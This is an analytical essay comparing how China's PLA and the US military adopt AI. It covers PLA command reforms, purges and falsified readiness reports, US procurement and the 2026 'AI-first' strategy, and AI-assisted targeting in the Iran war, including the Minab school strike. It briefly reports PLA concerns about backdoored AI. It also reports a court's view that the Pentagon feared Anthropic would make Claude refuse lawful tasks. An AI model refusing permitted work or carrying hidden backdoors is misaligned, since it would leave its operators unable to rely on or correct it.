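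Many in the PLA doubted their own commanders too. *Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) reports that Chinese leaders began to criticise the "five incapables" in 2015. They said some commanders could not judge a situation, understand what their superiors wanted, make decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises.

| When | Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | The commission absorbed the work of the four General Departments | Power bases that undermined the commission |
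| 2016 | Five theatre commands replaced the seven military regions | Army dominance and no standing wartime headquarters |
| 2015 | The PLA created the Strategic Support Force | Space, cyber and electronic warfare units scattered among several departments |
| By 2023 | The PLA cut about 300,000 troops, mostly from the army, leaving about 2 million | A force built to defend territory on land |
| 2024 | Three new forces replaced the Strategic Support Force | Probably an extra layer of command, and data networks with no force of their own |

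Each theatre command controls the army, navy, air force and non-nuclear missile units in its area. Its headquarters works in peacetime much as it would in a war, so officers from different services can practise together.

The Strategic Support Force lasted little more than eight years. In April 2024 the PLA divided it into an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, all directly under the commission. The Cyberspace Force has five regional bases, and Kania thinks each supplies a theatre command with intelligence from intercepted signals. The Information Support Force runs the networks that connect sensors, headquarters and weapons.

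The Information Support Force matters most of the three for AI, because a model that plans an operation for ships, aircraft and missile units needs data from all of them in a usable form. The PLA's early command systems could not easily share data between services, and the PLA began standardising them only in the early 2000s. Kania expects the new force to lead work to bring new technologies into the PLA's networks.

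Even so, the PLA has no known large unit that it designed around AI from the start, the way Germany designed the panzer division around tanks. It may have smaller experimental units that outsiders can't see. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, judged that nobody could accurately measure how far the PLA had integrated AI into its existing forces.

### Intelligentization

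In 2020, Xi Jinping summarised the PLA's modernisation as mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes how each stage builds on the one before. Mechanization gives the PLA modern weapons in large numbers. Informatization connects them and collects their data. Intelligentization uses AI to make sense of the data, speed up decisions and let some weapons act by themselves. The stages overlap in practice, since the PLA is still working on its networks while it experiments with AI.

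Wang and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, read more than 100 articles from PLA-linked journals and newspapers. Many were about using AI in kill chains, the steps from finding a target to hitting it and checking the damage. The writers wanted AI to combine information from different services, coordinate groups of uncrewed weapons and move data faster. *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, printed one or two such articles a month from January 2024 to July 2025, the period the study covered.

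PLA strategists also want to break the enemy's kill chains. They see modern war as a contest between systems of sensors, networks and weapons, and they expect to attack command and sensor networks first. An American destroyer, for example, can fire missiles at ships far beyond the horizon only if an aircraft or satellite sends it their location. If the PLA jams the satellite link and drives away the aircraft, the destroyer's missiles become much less useful. AI could help the PLA choose which links to attack and find the backup links when the enemy switches to them.

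Part of this strategy starts in peacetime. Kania cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign exposed in 2023, as an example of hackers gaining access to critical infrastructure that China could disrupt in a war. The strategy also creates a risk for China, because a military that relies on AI and shared data gives its enemy similar targets.

Xi repeated his support for military AI in July 2026 at a study session of the Politburo, the party's leadership body. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and for the PLA to "gradually establish an intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026). He also asked for rigorous testing under combat conditions, and demanded the party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and a continued fight against corruption. The published account doesn't specify which units should change or by when.

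Two articles in the journal *China Military Science*, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Internetua, gave more detail in August. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted the PLA to collect huge amounts of combat data, use algorithms to produce the best plans and have AI automate decisions in real time. Scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed that people and machines work together more closely to make decisions. Zhu thought China could gain large strategic advantages from fairly small investments, much like the idea of "leapfrog development" that Chinese officials described to Allen in 2018.

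PLA writers also warned that the PLA lacked data and good algorithms and that many commanders knew too little about AI. They worried about hidden backdoors and about "information cocoons", in which a system keeps showing commanders what they already believe. Chinese experts cited in CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* had similar concerns about data and also doubted the PLA's sensors, technical standards and testing. But Wang and colleagues found little discussion of AI agents escaping human control or of AI escalating a crisis. The PLA articles are by scholars and officers, so they are better evidence of what the PLA is thinking about than of what its units do.

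### AI aids for inexperienced officers

The PLA hopes that AI will help commanders with the weaknesses it has criticised since 2015. The idea gained support in 2016, when the AI program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. PLA scholars debated what the match meant for command, and the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department called for AI decision aids the same year. The National University of Defense Technology later developed a wargame-playing system called War Skull. Kania reports that such PLA systems may have begun to move from wargames into operational use.

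Newer aids use language models. Defense One (2025) reports that the Aiwu LLM+ system, from a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University, combines a language model with data analysis and a virtual assistant that helps plan tasks. An officer could ask such a system which roads a convoy should take, or have it draft orders for several units at once.

AI aids should help more with some of the "five incapables" than with others. A system that combines reports on a map can help an officer judge a situation, and one trained on thousands of wargames can suggest where to send troops. Software is less able to explain what a superior means by a vague order, and least able to deal with events its developers never imagined. An officer who can't judge a situation may also fail to notice when the system's assessment is wrong.

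FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) describes AI wargames and planning systems as China's substitute for combat experience. They can give officers a lot of practice cheaply. But officers can learn from a wargame only what its designers put in. If the designers assume that Chinese radios will work under American jamming, officers and the AI will both learn plans that depend on working radios. Kania notes that PLA wargaming experts know real battles are far more complex and uncertain than their games.

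### Two leaders in every unit

PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, who is responsible for loyalty to the party and shares authority over important decisions. Jones and colleagues warn in their November 2026 study, *Peace Disease*, that this arrangement could cause disagreement and confusion in combat and slow the PLA's response.

Requiring a commander and a commissar to agree on decisions could reduce the benefit of AI. Suppose a headquarters needs 60 minutes to plan a strike, and its commander and commissar need another 30 to approve it. If AI makes planning twelve times as fast, cutting it to 5 minutes, the whole process takes 35 minutes instead of 90, which is only about 2.6 times as fast. To gain much more, the PLA would have to change how commanders and commissars approve plans.

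The friction may be smaller than it looks from outside. Wirth notes that the PLA now recruits commissars from its own ranks, so they think of themselves as soldiers rather than civilian overseers. A commander and a commissar who have trained together might agree quickly. The Soviet Union, whose commissars were the model for China's, gave its commanders sole authority in October 1942, in the second year of its war with Germany. China could do the same in a long war, but might not have time in a short one over Taiwan.

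### Purges and false reports

Xi's purges have reached the top of the PLA. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the head of its Joint Staff Department. Of the six officers Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin is left. He made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. In October 2026 the party promoted him to the Politburo, and ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) still described him as the commission's only remaining general.

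The vacancies extend well below the commission. In August, CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported that newly promoted generals had taken over key commands but that acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. Tirk (2026) lists corruption, disloyalty to the party and damage to the PLA's ability to fight among the reasons officials have given for the purges. Removing corrupt officers could make the PLA more effective, but only if their replacements are better commanders. Jones and colleagues worry that the party may be choosing the replacements for loyalty.

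Corruption can also leave commanders with false information. Jones and his co-authors mention fabricated maintenance books, training certificates and unit performance reports. A commander who believes such records may send out a unit that isn't ready.

The Soviet army shows how a purge can set back the use of a new technology. Stalin's purge of 1937–38 removed three of its five marshals, including Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who had promoted deep attacks by massed tanks. The army broke up its large tank corps in 1939, partly because of what it thought it had learned in the Spanish Civil War, and started rebuilding them only in the summer of 1940. Xi's purges have been far less bloody, and the Soviet army did recover, but only after several years and enormous losses.

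Some doubt that the purges have slowed China much. According to *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026), the Pentagon's December 2025 report concluded that the PLA was still progressing towards its 2027 goals, including the ability to fight a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon published its report a month before the announcement about Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. Factories can also keep delivering ships and missiles when headquarters are short of generals, so progress in equipment is weak evidence about the state of command.

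### The evidence in *Peace Disease*

Jones and colleagues interviewed foreign military personnel who had encountered the PLA at sea, in the air or on land, most of whom did not want to be named. These interviewees could judge how well a pilot flies or a ship manoeuvres better than how a Chinese headquarters would work in a war. The study also draws on Chinese documents and earlier research.

Jones and his co-authors deliberately looked for weaknesses because most analysts concentrate on the PLA's improvements, and this purpose also affects the study's findings. They found that China had become more competent in almost every area, but that it would probably struggle to coordinate its services in a major war. They also expected it to have difficulty with targets that commanders had not planned for in advance, such as mobile missile launchers.

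Chinese critics support some of these findings. A Chinese scholar complained that training had too little "smell of gunpowder", and Chinese studies described heavily scripted pilot training as "nanny-style", according to Ma (2026) in *China's military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons*. One mistake can end an officer's career, so officers have reason to keep exercises easy. An AI system trained on data from those exercises would learn little about how the PLA fights when things go wrong.

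China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, when its forces performed poorly. Its air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967. The PLA calls the effects of this long peace "peace disease". But Jones and his co-authors point out that every military, including America's, would face serious problems in a war against another major power. The United States has fought often since 1979, though against insurgents and much weaker states.

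Prussia also succeeded despite its lack of recent war experience. It fought no major war between 1815 and 1864, a peace about as long as China's, while Austria had fought France in 1859. Prussia's officers prepared with wargames, staff rides and large manoeuvres, then found and corrected faults in a small war against Denmark before they fought Austria. For the PLA, honest exercises may therefore matter more than its lack of a recent war. China could improve its exercises in peacetime, but its officers would have to feel safe reporting failure.

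### Lim on commanders and AI

The political scientist Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi's distrust of his commanders explains both the purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI, because he hopes machines will make up for the commanders he removes. Researchers who studied the PLA's procurement requests had already suggested that Chinese leaders might use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

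To find out whether the PLA accepts this idea, Lim searched a collection of more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of Chinese keywords. About 57,000 of the articles were on AI, command or party control. He counted those in which a human commander makes the final decision or is responsible for it.

| | 2018 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles mentioning AI, intelligentization or uncrewed systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
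| Articles giving a human commander final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |

Lim found almost no support in the newspaper for replacing commanders with AI. Its writers usually said that only a human could bear responsibility for war. He concludes that Xi is imposing a policy that the PLA's official statements reject, and gives this as one reason to doubt that the policy will work.

This part of the argument is weak. Articles linking AI with command roughly tripled over the same period, so the proportion that defended human authority rose only a little. The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, publishes *PLA Daily*, so the newspaper is poor evidence that the PLA disagrees with him. An AI system can also replace most of a commander's skill without taking away his authority, because a weak officer who approves whatever it recommends still formally makes the final decision.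 Zhu's August article, in a different military publication, openly supported automating decisions.

Lim's second argument, about data, is much stronger. He thinks that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what their leaders want to hear, and AI planning systems will then use the false reports. Suppose a brigade has 70 working armoured vehicles out of 100, but its commander reports 95. A planning system might assign the brigade a task that needs 90, and the brigade would arrive 20 short. A more capable model would not solve the problem if it had no way to detect that the number was false.

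The PLA knows that its units falsify reports. At the end of 2025 the commission issued disciplinary rules against "fabricated training results". *PLA Daily* mentioned data fabrication 24 times in the first half of 2026, up from six in all of 2025, although this may reflect the new rules rather than more cheating. Its writers also discussed the quality of AI training data in detail. But Lim found no article that connected false reports from frightened officers with the performance of military AI. He acknowledges that PLA experts may understand the connection but be unable to publish it, because doing so would mean criticising Xi's purges.

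Lim also recognises that false reports affect some kinds of AI much more than others. A system that identifies ships in satellite images is trained on the images and hardly depends on readiness reports. Many of the PLA's requests to suppliers were for recognition systems like this, so the purges should do them less harm. False reports are most dangerous for planning and logistics systems. Sensors could help there by recording whether a vehicle's engine runs and how far the vehicle travels, without relying on an officer's report. The PLA would still need honest people to install and maintain the sensors.

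### Change from above and initiative below

Centralised rule has helped China reorganise its forces from above. Xi's two predecessors, Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, knew about many of the PLA's problems but lacked the power to fix them. Jiang had chaired the Central Military Commission for eight years before he could cut 500,000 troops, and Hu never managed to reorganise the military regions. Xi took over in late 2012 and had abolished both the regions and the General Departments by early 2016.

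Kania's Harvard dissertation, *China's Command Revolution*, uses the PLA to test theories of why militaries innovate. Scholars have attributed innovation to a country's strategic culture, relations between political leaders and officers, the habits of large organisations, or imitation of foreign forces. Kania found that the PLA had changed its command concepts, structures, technology, political work and training much more than many experts on China expected, although it had no recent war to learn from. Those experts had thought a party-controlled military would innovate little and keep a rigid system of command.

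She thinks ideas about future technology explain these changes better than the older theories do. Chinese leaders set a priority, and networks of officers, strategists and scientists turn it into detailed concepts that influence how the PLA trains and organises. The PLA's reaction to the AlphaGo match fits this account well. Within about a year of the match, without any defeat or new war, AI decision aids went from a topic of debate to part of a national plan.

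The larger reforms, however, also required a leader with enough power over the generals. Chinese officers had discussed the need for joint command for years under Jiang and Hu, but little happened. Relations between the party and the military therefore seem to explain more of the timing than Kania's theory does. Her evidence also comes largely from Chinese textbooks, journals and media, which are better sources on new concepts than on how officers would behave in combat.

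The reforms have been less successful in encouraging subordinates to take initiative. PLA doctrine calls for mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. But Wirth found that strict party discipline and Xi's concentration of power lead officers at every level to pass decisions upwards. He expects the services to work together well only when a new generation of commanders has experience outside its own service.

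Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026) describe three possible outcomes in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future*. If the PLA fully adopted mission command, it would decide faster and keep fighting when an enemy damaged its headquarters. If it kept central control, it would remain slow. If senior leaders supported delegation but mid-level officers refused to trust their subordinates, some units would perform well and others would exceed their orders. The researchers expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete.

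Kania is more optimistic. She believes Chinese leaders already allow more freedom in some kinds of operation than in others, depending on the risk, and that training against realistic opponents has improved PLA commanders. Advocates of delegation inside the PLA could argue that the party would keep control "when it matters", as Beauchamp-Mustafaga put it in Military Times' *China’s military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025). Tirk's *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) describes a continuing debate among scholars, some of whom doubt that the PLA can ever overcome its organisational problems or its main purpose of protecting party rule.

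AI could help the PLA avoid choosing between control and speed. A general who receives live data from every unit can give more orders himself, and a drone that finds its own targets doesn't need a trusted lieutenant nearby. *The PLA and Mission Command* describes officers and soldiers relying more on central orders and automated decisions, and warns that this leaves them open to cyberattack. The weakness would be greatest in a war with the United States, which traditionally tries to damage an enemy's command system early. Units that lost contact with headquarters would have to rely on officers used to waiting for orders.

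### How Germany trained and delegated

The German army had practised mission command for decades before it had panzer divisions. The Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men, so it trained many of them to do the jobs of higher ranks. After it defeated Poland in 1939, its high command collected critical reports from the units involved and spent the winter correcting the faults those units had found. PLA officers who fabricate training results deprive their own high command of this kind of information.

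Delegation mattered at Sedan in May 1940. General Heinz Guderian, who commanded the panzer divisions there, turned most of them west the day after they crossed the Meuse, though the French could still have attacked his bridgehead. His superiors twice ordered him to stop. He threatened to resign, got permission for a "reconnaissance in force", and used it to keep advancing with most of his troops. A PLA general who did the same today might be investigated even if he won.

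The German army delegated decisions under a dictatorship in 1940, so military delegation can coexist with central political control. But that delegation depended on Hitler's tolerance. In December 1941 he took personal command of the army, restricted his generals' freedom to retreat and dismissed Guderian. Xi's purges suggest that he trusts his generals less than Hitler did in 1940.

Unlike a tank, AI can make some decisions itself, so the PLA may need less initiative from junior officers than Germany did. But software is most dependable in situations its developers have prepared for. Guderian's superiors wanted him to wait for the infantry, and a machine following their plan would have done so instead of advancing as he did.

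## How quickly the American military adopts AI

The American military has adopted AI quickly for finding targets and for office work, but slowly where AI would replace crewed aircraft. This matters to China because a follower has its best chance when the inventor fails to make full use of a new technology, as the Royal Navy did with the aircraft carrier.

### Scharre on the end of the stealth lead

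Paul Scharre, executive vice-president of the Center for a New American Security, argued in Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) that drones and AI will not give the United States the kind of lead it had with stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Cheap drones are sold around the world, and distillation helps keep Chinese AI models only a few months behind American ones. Scharre therefore thinks that which military adopts an AI tool first matters more than which country develops it first. He cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle of land wars between 1956 and 1992, in which the opponents' military technology was on average less than three years apart. If most opponents have similar equipment, differences in how they use it must explain many of the results.

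Scharre says the United States and China are at "essentially technological parity" in AI. This is roughly true of models but not of compute, which he compares to the factories of the industrial age. He wants Washington to restrict China's access to chips and its copying of American models, and thinks this might extend the American lead from three months to eighteen. The extra time would be useful only if the American military spent it learning to use AI.

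### Carriers, careers and budgets

Much of the American military's money goes to crewed ships and aircraft, and many careers depend on them. Federal law requires the Navy to keep at least eleven aircraft carriers in operation, so it can't simply retire a few to pay for drones. The law also reserves command of a carrier for naval aviators and flight officers. An ambitious officer therefore has good reason to fly in aircraft instead of specialising in drones.

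Scharre gives examples from the other services. The Army let enlisted soldiers control drones and readily accepted automatic take-off and landing, while the Air Force resisted both because it thought of drone operators as pilots. But the Air Force used its operators more efficiently. They flew missions over Iraq and Afghanistan from bases in the United States. The Army sent its operators to the war zone, so about two-thirds of them were at home between deployments and not flying.

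For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, or 1.4 per cent of its $961.6 billion budget request. It requested slightly more, $13.8 billion, for two crewed aircraft, the B-21 bomber and the F-47 fighter. The 2027 request included about $54 billion for autonomous warfare in a budget of $1.5 trillion, which would raise the share to 3.6 per cent. But nearly all of the $54 billion depended on a separate spending bill, so the request is better evidence of what Pentagon leaders want than of what they can spend.

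Procurement rules slow even popular programmes. The services start drafting a budget about two years before they can spend the money. An office that asked for an AI system in early 2026 might get the funds in October 2027, by which time the model it wanted would be several versions out of date. New software also needs an authorization to operate, a formal decision that it is secure enough for a particular network. One part of the Pentagon may not accept another's approval, so the supplier may have to repeat the process. Scharre (2026) attributes the delays to bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change, and rejects the idea that ethics policies caused them.

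### The X-47B

Northrop Grumman built two X-47B drones to find out whether an uncrewed jet could operate from a carrier. In 2013 one of them took off from the USS *George H.W. Bush* and later landed on it by itself, which is one of the hardest tasks in flying. In 2015 an X-47B refuelled in the air. That year the Navy secretary, Ray Mabus, said the F-35 would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy bought.

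The Navy never developed a combat version. Officials and members of Congress argued for years over whether the next carrier drone should be a stealthy long-range bomber or mainly a surveillance aircraft. In February 2016 the Pentagon chose neither and asked for a tanker to refuel crewed fighters. Boeing won the contract with the MQ-25. The Navy hoped to have it in service by 2024, but it ran at least two years late. The Navy has also planned another crewed fighter, the F/A-XX.

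Scharre believes the Navy chose a tanker to save pilots' jobs. Space on a carrier is limited, so each combat drone takes the place of a crewed fighter, while a tanker supports the fighters. The Navy's submarine officers have accepted underwater drones much more readily, because the drones add to what a submarine can do without replacing it.

The choice of a tanker affects how close a carrier must come to its targets. By common estimates, the Navy's main fighter can strike targets about 800 kilometres from its carrier, and China's DF-21D missile can reach ships about 1,500 kilometres away. The X-47B could fly about 3,900 kilometres, so a combat version might have hit targets up to 1,900 kilometres away and returned. The carrier could then have stayed beyond the range of the DF-21D, though not of China's DF-26.

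The Navy's decision was more reasonable than Scharre suggests. The tanker should extend the fighters' reach to between 1,400 and 1,600 kilometres, which recovers much of the difference. The X-47B had never carried a weapon, and the Navy's fighters were spending many of their flights refuelling one another. Concern for pilots' jobs probably influenced the decision, but it may not have been the only reason.

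China has since moved towards flying combat drones from ships, an idea the US Navy set aside. In December 2024 it launched the *Sichuan*, an amphibious assault ship with an aircraft catapult, and analysts expect the ship to carry such drones. If it does, the Chinese navy could be the first to put into regular service a type of aircraft the Americans flew in 2013.

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy intended to remove many of these obstacles. It orders the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, to become an "AI-first" force. It begins with seven "pace-setting projects":

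| Project | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Have elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents that help commanders, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Ender's Foundry | Improve simulations of war against enemies that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
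| Project Grant | Deter enemies through changing pressure instead of fixed deployments |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million military and civilian staff access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy AI agents for office work quickly and safely |

Each project has a single leader, who must show progress to senior officials every month. Hegseth gave the projects six months to put something in front of their first users.

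The next step is to spread the projects' methods. Each service, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own that would follow the first seven. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranks these projects by speed and impact. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model*, a Foreign Policy Research Institute analysis of the strategy, calls this "forced replication" and considers it promising because the Pentagon has usually failed at adopting technology, not at inventing it.

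The strategy also makes it harder for offices to withhold data. They had 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data, and the AI office can order them to release data to anyone with a security clearance and a valid purpose. An office that refuses a request from the AI office must justify its refusal to a senior official within seven days.

To speed up accreditation, Hegseth told officials to be quicker to accept one another's authorizations to operate. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The last major step is to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. If the American military did this, the PLA would continue to field comparable AI much later, even if Chinese models were nearly as good.

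The strategy openly accepts the risks of moving fast, stating that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave as its users intend. The Foreign Policy Research Institute sees three ways the plan could fail. Wider data sharing gives spies more to steal, and frequent model updates could make the military dependent on a few suppliers. The hardest problem is enforcement, since an office that gains nothing from sharing its data may comply slowly or only on paper.

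### Results so far

GenAI.mil has the clearest public results. The Pentagon launched the site in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and promised other companies' models soon. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok arrived only on 31 August 2026, almost nine months later (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The delay shows that getting several suppliers' models onto one network took much longer than a month. It doesn't prove that the Pentagon misses its 30-day goal for updates, because adding a new supplier takes longer than updating a model already on the site.

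GenAI.mil had 1.5 million users in June, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. By September it had more than 2 million in a single week, about two-thirds of those eligible, according to Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. These figures don't measure how much the military gains from the site. Staff use it to write reports to Congress and fill in travel forms, and its versions of ChatGPT and Grok handle only unclassified information.

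Staffing has not kept up at the Pentagon office responsible for checking that the AI works responsibly. Congress's auditors found that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

Hegseth has also begun to address the problem of careers. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that set a deadline of 4 December for telling the services to create career fields in robotics. A sailor or soldier could then specialise in drones and still hope for promotion.

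The command should begin work by October 2027, but Congress has to approve it. It would change how the American military is organised more than anything in the January strategy would, and the PLA has no known equivalent. But for now it is mostly a plan, and a new headquarters cannot by itself make the Navy give up fighters for drones.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the drone-video programme Project Maven. The system combines hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets. Anthropic's Claude helped it reason about this information, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by a US Air Force officer. The Trump administration said in a lawsuit over an xAI data centre that Grok also had a part in the Iran war, according to Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump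 Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran*.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said AI had cut some tasks from hours or days to seconds. Another commander said warnings now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

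AI does not fully explain the number of strikes. American and allied aircraft hit about 150 separate targets on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War without it, and guided weapons have since become far more common. Planners also had years to prepare a target list for the first day in Iran. Fast targeting probably helped more later, when commanders often redirected aircraft in flight.

The war shows that a large American command can start using language models in combat fairly quickly. Anthropic and Palantir announced only in November 2024 that they would offer Claude to defence agencies. Maven as a whole took much longer, since the original project began in 2017. The campaign also used AI to speed up bombing from crewed aircraft, which the United States already did well, so it was a case of adopting a technology but not yet a military innovation.

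The speed did not produce a victory either. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was "mostly exhausted", and in November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, says leaders confused the speed and number of strikes with success. This criticism of American strategy doesn't mean that the military was slow to adopt AI, but it means that adopting AI quickly may bring less advantage than the strike figures suggest.

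### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and an American database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. For years, satellite images had shown a playground, separate entrances, and walls dividing the school from the military area. Some analysts noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) takes this account from a Bloomberg report on a Pentagon inquiry that had not been released by late November. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry also blamed short deadlines and heavy reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly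 US Strike* (IBTimes UK, 2026) adds cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault in the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played any role in it.

If the account is right, people made the first mistake, and a military without AI could have bombed the same building. But AI may have made the mistake harder to catch. A system that ranks hundreds of targets can make a wrong entry look as reliable as the rest, and people who must approve targets quickly have little time to examine each one. AI designed to compare the database with recent images might have prevented the strike, but Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely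 ask for features like this. False reports would pose the same danger in the PLA's planning systems.

### Models that belong to private companies

The best AI models belong to private companies, which decide what to sell and on what terms, whereas the British government owned the dreadnoughts it ordered. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies earn far more from civilian customers, so threatening to take its business elsewhere gives the Pentagon limited influence over them.

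The January strategy told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into contracts for AI. Anthropic already sold Claude to the military but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from a court opinion:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept the new terms |
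| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth declares that Claude is a "supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The Pentagon orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |

Hegseth made his declaration on the fourth day of the war on Iran, in which American forces were using Claude. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered lawful. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full appeals court to rehear the case.

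The military and Anthropic both had serious concerns. A commander can't depend on a weapon or planning system if the supplier may change what the system will do, and this risk increases if the military installs a new model every month. Anthropic did not want its models to control armed drones without human oversight or to help the government spy on Americans.

Losing one supplier does the Pentagon limited harm while others sell similar models. But if the best alternative to Anthropic's model were two months behind it, the Pentagon would lose two months of an American lead that is probably only three to six months.

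The dispute has also made some engineers less willing to work with the military. More than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to reject the Pentagon's demands, and over 600 Google employees opposed any classified use of their company's models. Google had already withdrawn from Project Maven in 2018 after staff protests. The Pentagon then published ethical principles for AI, which answered many researchers' concerns, and Scharre wants its current leaders to repair relations in a similar way.

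The PLA has less to fear from suppliers who object than the Pentagon does. Chinese companies have less freedom to refuse the state, and no developer can take back an open-weight model once the PLA has downloaded it. The Pentagon could protect itself by running open-weight models too, but the best ones are Chinese.

### Combat data and experience

The January strategy counts data from two decades of military operations among America's main advantages and claims that no other military can replicate them. China has nothing similar after its long peace. The Iran campaign probably produced records of which targets Maven suggested, which ones people rejected and what many of the strikes hit. Iran also launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and recordings of them could help train air-defence systems.

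Much of this data would be less useful against China. The United States controlled the skies over Iran, while the PLA has far stronger air defences and plans to attack American networks and satellites from the start. A war over Taiwan would also involve many more ships and mobile launchers, and many Chinese targets would look different from Iranian ones. Iran's attacks on American bases may be the best preview of what China would try. They destroyed a radar aircraft and hit five refuelling aircraft and several ground radars.

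The data also has to be accurate. Lewis warns that a military that doesn't check the results of its AI-supported operations can't tell whether its tools are helping. If analysts record a strike on a school as a successful strike on a military base, they will teach the next system to repeat the error. The Pentagon has weakened its ability to catch such mistakes by leaving posts empty in its responsible-AI office and reportedly cutting the staff who work on civilian harm.

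The experience of American personnel is probably more valuable than the data. Analysts and aircrews have used AI in a real war and seen some of the ways it fails, while PLA officers have only exercises and wargames to learn from. But American personnel change jobs every few years, so the military will lose much of this experience unless it puts the lessons into its training.
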